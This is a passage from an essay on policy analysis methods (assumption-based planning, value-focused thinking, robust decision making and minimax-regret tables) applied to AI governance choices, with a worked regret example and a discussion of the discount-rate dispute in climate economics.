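Separate ratings matter because people can oppose the same policy for different reasons. Suppose 20 people rate the ban from 1 (very undesirable) to 4 (very desirable), and ten choose 1 while ten choose 4. The average is 2.5, a neutral rating that nobody gave. In the next round, six of the ten opponents might say that the ban wouldn't work because copies would circulate anyway. The other four might say that governments have no right to stop people from publishing software, even if a ban would work. Evidence about how copies spread could persuade the six, but there is no reason to expect it to change the other four's minds.

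The organiser still has a lot of influence. Vague questions tend to produce vague answers, and a summary can make one side look foolish. It would help if someone from each side approved the summary of its position before it went out. Choosing participants is harder. The Centre for Future Generations used elements of an ordinary Delphi and kept industry out to protect its independence. In a policy Delphi, excluding industry would remove some of the people best able to defend open publication or explain why a levy would fail. An organiser could invite them and label their reasons as coming from industry, without giving names, so that the other participants could consider industry's interest when judging the arguments.

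If the group still disagrees at the end, those who want to keep models open could draft one ending and those who want the ban could draft another, both based on the same technical events. Each side would then mark where the other had assumed good luck.

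## Testing whether advice survives other values

Two groups that write rival endings will probably also give opposite advice, one to ban the open publication of powerful models and the other to allow it on conditions. Each can show that its policy turns out well by its own standards. A government choosing between them also needs to know whether each policy would still make sense if the facts turned out differently, or if the other group were right about what matters. Policy analysts have good methods for testing advice against uncertain facts, and with some care they can use the same methods to test it against other values.

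### Assumptions that hold up a plan

Assumption-based planning is a way to check a finished plan for what could make it fail. RAND researchers developed it around 1990, while helping the US Army to think 30 years ahead. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) focuses on assumptions whose failure would significantly change the plan, which RAND later called load-bearing assumptions. For example, the Army's assumption that its long-range weapons would work was load-bearing, but its assumption that it would fight alongside allies wasn't, because it would have operated in much the same way without them. An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail within the period the plan covers.

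Planners then prepare for the failure of any assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable. Dewar illustrates this in a later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, with a plan for dinner on a restaurant patio. A forecast of rain is a signpost, which warns that an assumption may fail. Booking a table is a shaping action, which makes an assumption more likely to hold. Asking a neighbour today whether you could borrow their car on Friday is a hedging action, which prepares you in case your own car breaks down.

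Most load-bearing assumptions are unwritten, so planners have to infer them from the actions the plan calls for. Dewar and colleagues advise looking at choices and ignoring statements of quality. "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" reveals little, since no army would aim for the lowest, but "We will stress offensive operations" implies something about the wars the Army expects. Similarly, a government's decision to put all its computing power into one project reveals far more about its assumptions than a promise to build trustworthy AI.

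This table applies the method to three assumptions behind the US–China deal in Plan A. The actions are only illustrations.

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| China would rather accept inspections than race. | China refuses a small trial inspection. | The US opens some of its own data centres first. | The US prepares safety rules it could adopt alone. |
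| AI advisers help voters and politicians to decide well. | Audits show that the advisers favour their makers. | Governments pay for independent tests. | No step in the plan waits for the advisers. |
| Governments may read nearly all AI traffic for the sake of safety. | Voters or courts reject a smaller scheme. | The law limits what officials can do with what they read. | The monitoring law expires unless parliament renews it. |

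The last row contains a value judgment. Dewar and colleagues allow for "evaluative" assumptions, but they test whether an assumption is vulnerable by looking for an event that could make it fail, and no event can make a value false. Even if voters rejected the monitoring scheme, they could be wrong. It seems better to call a value vulnerable when people whose cooperation the plan needs could reasonably reject it. By that standard, the third assumption is very vulnerable, even if nothing unexpected happens.

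Organisations may also avoid discussing some assumptions. Dewar and colleagues found that the Army's plan assumed a separate Army would still exist in 15 years, and they classed this assumption as suppressed rather than unnoticed. They describe politics as a view about which assumptions matter, and recommend occasionally reviewing even the suppressed ones, in private if necessary. An AI company's plan for superintelligence presumably assumes that the company should be the one to build it, and its planners may find it hard to list that assumption.

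### Objectives before options

Ralph Keeney's value-focused thinking starts before there is a plan. People usually list their options and only then ask what they want. Keeney calls this order "backward" in *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review), because values are the principles people use to judge any option. According to a summary of Keeney's book *Value-Focused Thinking*, explicit values also help people find new options and notice opportunities to act before an event forces them to.

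Suppose an official asks whether to ban open models, a question with only two answers. If the official starts with goals instead, they might be to keep small firms safe from attack, make good AI affordable for public services, and prevent anyone from controlling everyone else's access to it. The official may then think of a third option, early access for security teams, which serves all three goals and appears in the rival ending to "Decentralised Mayhem".

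It also helps to ask why each goal matters. "Stay ahead of China" may be a means of protecting Taiwan, in which case another policy might protect it better. If it is an end in itself, whoever set the goal has to explain why national rank matters in itself.

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite Paul Nutt's finding that organisations decide better when they use a wider set of criteria, and that firms often use too few. Keeney's method helps with this, but it doesn't determine whose objectives go on the list. An official who already favours a ban can write down objectives that only a ban would meet, so it is worth having someone else write a separate list before either of them sees the options.

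### Running a policy through thousands of futures

Once people have objectives and options, they can use robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, to see where each option fails. It has five steps:

1. The people involved agree on a list of goals, options and uncertainties, and on a computer model that connects them.
2. Analysts run every option through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with different assumptions about the uncertain facts.
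3. They search the results for the conditions under which each option misses its goals.
4. The group compares what it would gain and lose with each option.
5. It designs a better option and tests that one too.

Analysts often do the third step with "scenario discovery", which *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) describes as defining scenarios by where a proposed policy fails. The scenarios therefore come from the results rather than from a vote on which futures seem interesting. But a policy fails only in relation to a goal, so people with different goals will find different scenarios in the same results.

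In an early example, Lempert and colleagues compared carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology, both together and neither in 1,611 possible futures. Taxes alone did best if climate damage was small and new technologies spread easily. Otherwise the combination did best, and it was only slightly worse where taxes alone were better. People could therefore agree on the combination without agreeing on which future was likely. Lempert and colleagues also used a computer to search for futures that would overturn their conclusion and found none.

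*Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025) applied the method to AI. It distinguished horizontal automation, which replaces human labour, from vertical automation, which improves processes that are already automated. Sytsma tested 81 combinations of incentives and disincentives in thousands of futures. All the best combinations strongly encouraged vertical automation, whichever policy objective Sytsma used. Whether a government should also strongly encourage horizontal automation depended mainly on how hard new tasks are to automate and how fast automation spreads by itself.

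This result is encouraging because the main advice held up when the objective changed as well as when the facts changed. However, the objectives concerned economic growth and inequality, so someone who worries that the owners of automated factories will gain too much political power can't tell from this analysis whether encouraging vertical automation is wise.

### A regret table for three AI policies

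A small example shows how advice can be robust to uncertain facts and still depend entirely on values. It uses regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best policy for that future:

Regret of policy P in future F = (value of the best policy in F) − (value of P in F)

Each policy's maximum regret is its largest regret in any of the futures. The minimax-regret rule recommends the policy whose maximum regret is smallest, without requiring estimates of how likely each future is. According to *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the maximum shows how far a choice could end up from the best one.

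Suppose a government is considering three policies. It could put its computing power into one national project, license several competing companies, or pay for open access to models and computers. AI progress could be slow, steady or rapid. The table gives each policy two invented scores from 0 to 100, first for economic benefit and then for dispersal of power (how widely control over AI is spread).

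| Policy | Slow progress | Steady progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| National project | 50 and 30 | 80 and 20 | 100 and 10 |
| Licensing | 60 and 50 | 70 and 50 | 60 and 40 |
| Open access | 60 and 80 | 50 and 80 | 30 and 70 |

The government needs weights to combine the two scores. With equal weights, the national project is worth 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 30 = 40 if progress is slow. Open access is worth 70 in that future, more than any other policy, so the national project's regret is 30. If economic benefit gets 80% of the weight, the national project is worth 46 and open access is worth 64, so the regret falls to 18. The next table gives every combined value, with the regret in brackets.

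| Weights (benefit/dispersal) | Policy | Slow | Steady | Rapid | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | National project | 40 (30) | 50 (15) | 55 (0) | 30 |
| 50/50 | Licensing | 55 (15) | 60 (5) | 50 (5) | 15 |
| 50/50 | Open access | 70 (0) | 65 (0) | 50 (5) | **5** |
| 80/20 | National project | 46 (18) | 68 (0) | 82 (0) | **18** |
| 80/20 | Licensing | 58 (6) | 66 (2) | 56 (26) | 26 |
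| 80/20 | Open access | 64 (0) | 56 (12) | 38 (44) | 44 |

With equal weights, open access looks very robust, because it is never more than 5 points worse than the best policy, however fast AI improves. The 80/20 half of the table uses the same assumptions about AI, but there open access has the largest maximum regret of the three policies and the national project has the smallest.

Testing advice in more futures wouldn't show whether it survives other values. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) tests 100 climate policies in 100 possible states of the world, which gives 10,000 results, and then picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret. This tests the policies thoroughly against uncertainty about how the climate and the economy work. But the regrets are differences in welfare, so anyone who rejects the paper's definition of welfare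 has reason to doubt all 10,000 results.

Testing a policy against other values means varying the weights as well. In the AI example, open access has the smallest maximum regret as long as economic benefit gets less than about 56% of the weight. Licensing is best from there to about 73%, and the national project is best above that. These ranges are more useful than either half of the table because people can see whether their disagreement changes which policy is best. Two officials who give economic benefit 20% and 50% of the weight have very different values, but both should choose open access.

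A government that can't settle on one set of weights could choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret under both 50/50 and 80/20. Licensing would win with 26, ahead of the national project with 30 and open access with 44, although it wins under neither set alone. This compromise assumes that a point of regret is equally serious under both sets of weights. The result also depends on whose views the government includes, so someone could change it by getting a more extreme position onto the list. For example, if the second set were 90/10, the maximum regret from licensing would rise to 33 and the national project would win with 30.

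The rule is open to dispute. A cautious official might ignore regret and choose the policy with the best worst result. With 80/20 weights, that is licensing, which never falls below 56, while the national project can fall to 46. Adding an option can also change the ranking of the others. Suppose a fourth policy is worth 90 with 80/20 weights if progress is slow, but only 30 otherwise. Its maximum regret is 52, so nobody using the rule would choose it. But it raises the best available score for slow progress to 90, which increases the national project's maximum regret to 44 and leaves licensing with the lowest, at 32.

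Finding a policy that somebody won't regret is also different from learning what they value. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) makes this point about transplant policies. A guarantee of low regret for one set of policies generally doesn't carry over to another set, but a good estimate of each person's weights does. For example, if you know only that an official is content with open access, their weight on economic benefit could be anything up to 56%, and you would have to ask again if the options changed.

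### Low regret by whose standards?

Several recent AI policy proposals use the language of robustness. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) offers 23 "low-regret" recommendations. The phrase often just means a precaution whose downsides are small compared with what it might prevent, which is sensible to look for. But in the example above, open access has a maximum regret of 5 for one official and 44 for another, so anyone who calls a policy low-regret needs to say by which criteria.

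The same applies to *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which recommends that the US concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, and keep as many long-term options as possible open for its decision-makers. The strategy has the advantage of not depending on a forecast of AGI, but it does depend on the view that American decision-makers should have those options. People in other countries may have reservations about some of them.

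Workshops can test facts and values together if they invite people with different values. At its workshop on AI and work, Partnership on AI asked the 46 participants which actions would be worth taking in 2026 whichever of the two futures came about. If a union and an AI company both support an action, it has passed a modest test of values as well as facts. They may support it for incompatible reasons, but that need not matter until they have to decide how to carry it out.

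Other work applies the methods to written rules. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that companies' policies for holding back dangerous models work well inside one company but adapt poorly to what happens elsewhere, and proposes testing them against hundreds of futures. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) looks for the point at which universities' published rules stop working as AI goes from helping with a task, to doing it under delegation, to replacing the person. Because it studies documents, it can't show whether staff follow the rules, but it checks how the rules distribute authority and rights, which economic models usually leave out.

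### What the discount rate decided

Climate economists have had a long public argument about a value judgment inside a model, the discount rate, which determines how much a future loss is worth today. A loss of F dollars in t years has a present value of F / (1 + r)ᵗ, where r is the annual discount rate. Damage of $1 trillion in 100 years is worth about $249 billion today at a rate of 1.4%, but only about $12 billion at 4.5%. A government using the lower rate should therefore pay up to $249 billion now to prevent the damage, while one using the higher rate should pay only about a twentieth as much.

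In a 2006 review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern used a discount rate of 1.4% and recommended strong action at once. William Nordhaus used a much higher rate and, based on his own model of the climate and the economy, recommended a more gradual approach. Scientific American's *The Ethics of Climate Change* puts Nordhaus's rate at roughly 6%, which makes the same trillion dollars worth only $2.5 billion. The Cato Institute gives his baseline rate as 5.5% and reports that he traced his disagreement with Stern to the discount rate, not to climate science or economic modelling.

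A standard formula shows which part of the dispute was ethical:

r = δ + η × g

Here g is the growth rate of consumption per person, which is a forecast. δ and η involve value judgments. δ is how much less a benefit counts each year merely because it comes later, and η is how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, doubling someone's income halves the value of an extra dollar to them, and if η is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter.

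Stern's discount rate was roughly 0.1% + 1 × 1.3% = 1.4%, and Nordhaus's was 1.5% + 2 × 2% = 5.5%. If Nordhaus had used Stern's growth forecast, his rate would have been 1.5% + 2 × 1.3% = 4.1%, still 2.7 percentage points above Stern's. About two-thirds of the 4.1-point gap therefore came from δ and η. Stern thought it wrong to count people for less because they are born later, so his δ allowed only for the chance that humanity might not survive. Nordhaus chose δ and η to match the returns people actually get on investments. Using those returns to decide what we owe to future people is a value judgment, even though the returns themselves are facts.

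Making this explicit let readers who accepted the science put in their own rate and see how the advice changed. It also gave economists a more precise question to argue about, though it didn't end the dispute. Stern (2014), in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change Paper 2*, argued that in many discussions people had applied discounting wrongly, partly because they paid too little attention to how large the damage could be. Large enough damage can make the discount rate negative. If climate change made people 1% poorer every year, even Nordhaus's δ and η would give a rate of 1.5% + 2 × (−1%) = −0.5%. Damage of $1 trillion in 100 years would then be worth about $1.65 trillion today.

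The argument about future generations also obscured a judgment about people alive now. Take two regions where people consume $50,000 and $5,000 a year. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth ten times as much to people in the poorer region. Without adjustment, a model's optimal policy would therefore move large sums from rich regions to poor ones. To prevent this, some modellers multiplied each region's welfare by "Negishi weights", which here count the richer region's welfare ten times as much. A dollar of damage then counts the same everywhere. The economist Elizabeth Stanton criticised these weights in 2011 for building the existing distribution of income into the models. The weights are also hard to reconcile with discounting, since the models then count a dollar as worth less to richer people in the future but not to richer people today.

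In 2022, Tejal Kanitkar and colleagues criticised the pathways assessed by the UN's climate panel because they keep large gaps in income and energy use between rich and poor regions until 2050. The pathways show governments how the world could limit warming, which is easier if poor regions go on using little energy. Someone who thinks those regions are owed more energy could accept the forecast that the gaps will probably persist and still reject the pathways. AI scenarios that add up gains in dollars raise the same problem, because $1,000 for a software engineer counts as much as $1,000 for a farm worker.

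### Do decisions change?

There isn't much evidence that these methods change decisions. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) reports the best experiment. Participants were asked to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several goals and a very uncertain future. They all used a decision-support tool that encouraged them to explore many strategies, but some saw scenarios and others saw forecasts. Although both groups explored the options in similar ways, the scenario group significantly more often chose robust strategies, which did well across the whole range of uncertainty.

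The scenario group seems to have chosen differently largely because it paid more attention to the worst futures. So the way analysts present uncertainty can change what people choose, though this doesn't show that the scenario group chose better. Someone willing to risk a bad year for a larger average catch might reasonably prefer a less robust strategy. If scenarios make people more cautious without their noticing, the format may be influencing how they weigh losses against gains.

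There is even less evidence about managers. Phadnis et al. (2017) found only three earlier experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgment, and all three used students. Two reached opposite conclusions about whether scenarios make people more confident. In the third, scenarios reduced framing bias, which is the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. Participants also rated their own decisions as better, but that is weak evidence that the decisions were better.

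Practitioners can point to individual cases where these methods helped. Dewar describes a 1987 military plan that took for granted America's lead in long-range weapons. Once the planners noticed this assumption, they changed the plan to address it. In late 2000, a manufacturer's planners discovered that they had assumed the economy would keep booming. The market fell before they had fully considered a downturn, so the discovery only partly prepared them. Along the Colorado River, robust decision making helped parties with conflicting interests agree on where their water supplies were vulnerable and how to adapt.

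These cases show that planners sometimes find the methods useful, but they don't show what would have happened without them. Dewar and colleagues acknowledge that testing a planning method properly would require running a competing plan in parallel. The 2025 and 2026 work on AI doesn't yet have much of a record to examine. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* warns that well-made scenarios can fail to influence policy if the information is irrelevant, the right people don't support them or the organisation has no place for them in its work. Good analysis can also arrive too late, such as a regret table that reaches a minister after the vote.

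An AI ministry could cheaply test whether it helps to show officials which weights would reverse a recommendation. It could give a group of officials the same scenario and recommendation, and give half of them a table of those weights as well. If the officials with the table chose differently, or could explain more accurately why colleagues disagreed, the table would be worth including.

### False precision and values without a price

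The regret example doesn't require weights as precise as "80/20". Many people distrust weights because nobody's values are that precise, but here an official only has to judge whether economic benefit deserves less than 56% of the weight, more than 73% or something in between. An official who is sure that dispersal of power matters at least as much as economic benefit would give economic benefit at most 50%, and doesn't need to be more precise.

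The scores are often a more serious problem than the weights. If open access scored less than 10 for economic benefit in the rapid future, instead of 30, licensing would rank first under equal weights. Few people could justify choosing 30 over 9 for something so uncertain. Analysts should vary the scores as well as the weights, and say so when the best policy changes too often to recommend one.

Weights also mean nothing until people know what range each scale covers. Giving economic benefit 80% of the weight puts far more value on each percentage point of growth if a score of 100 means an economy 2% larger than if it means one twice as large. Instead of asking for abstract percentages, analysts can ask people whether they would rather go from 0 to 100 on one scale or on the other, and how much more they would value that improvement.

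Another objection is that some values can't be traded. Someone who believes that no government may hold unchecked power over its citizens can set a limit instead of a weight, as in the ranking of the British futures. Suppose they reject any policy that scores below 20 for dispersal of power in any future. This rules out the national project, which scores 10 if progress is rapid. With 80/20 weights, the maximum regret is then 6 for licensing and 18 for open access, so licensing is the better choice. Licensing had a maximum regret of 26 when the national project was still an option, but most of that came from comparing it with a policy this person considers impermissible.

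Analysts can also estimate the economic cost of refusing an option without putting a monetary value on the reasons for refusing it. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares a world that uses AI only as a tool with one that also allows autonomous AI agents. If the AI is safe, the economy with agents is on average about 3.6 times as large by 2045 as the one without. Some simulations with enormous growth seem to pull this average up, since growing 3.8 percentage points faster every year, the average gap, would make the economy only about twice as large. Giving up agents would make sense if the benefits the model omits, such as safety, stability or a fairer distribution, were worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on people's attitude to risk.

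Someone who thinks safety should never be traded away can read that figure as the amount their principle requires them to give up, and still hold to it. Others may find that they would give up half that amount but not all of it, in which case they were willing to trade safety after all.

Even an absolute limit involves a trade-off when the future is uncertain. Suppose the national project would concentrate too much power only if progress were rapid, and rapid progress had a 1% chance. Someone who insists that a government must never have such power has to decide whether a 1% risk of it is acceptable. If it isn't, they should ask whether licensing carries a smaller risk of the same result, because a rule that allows no risk would probably exclude every policy on the list.
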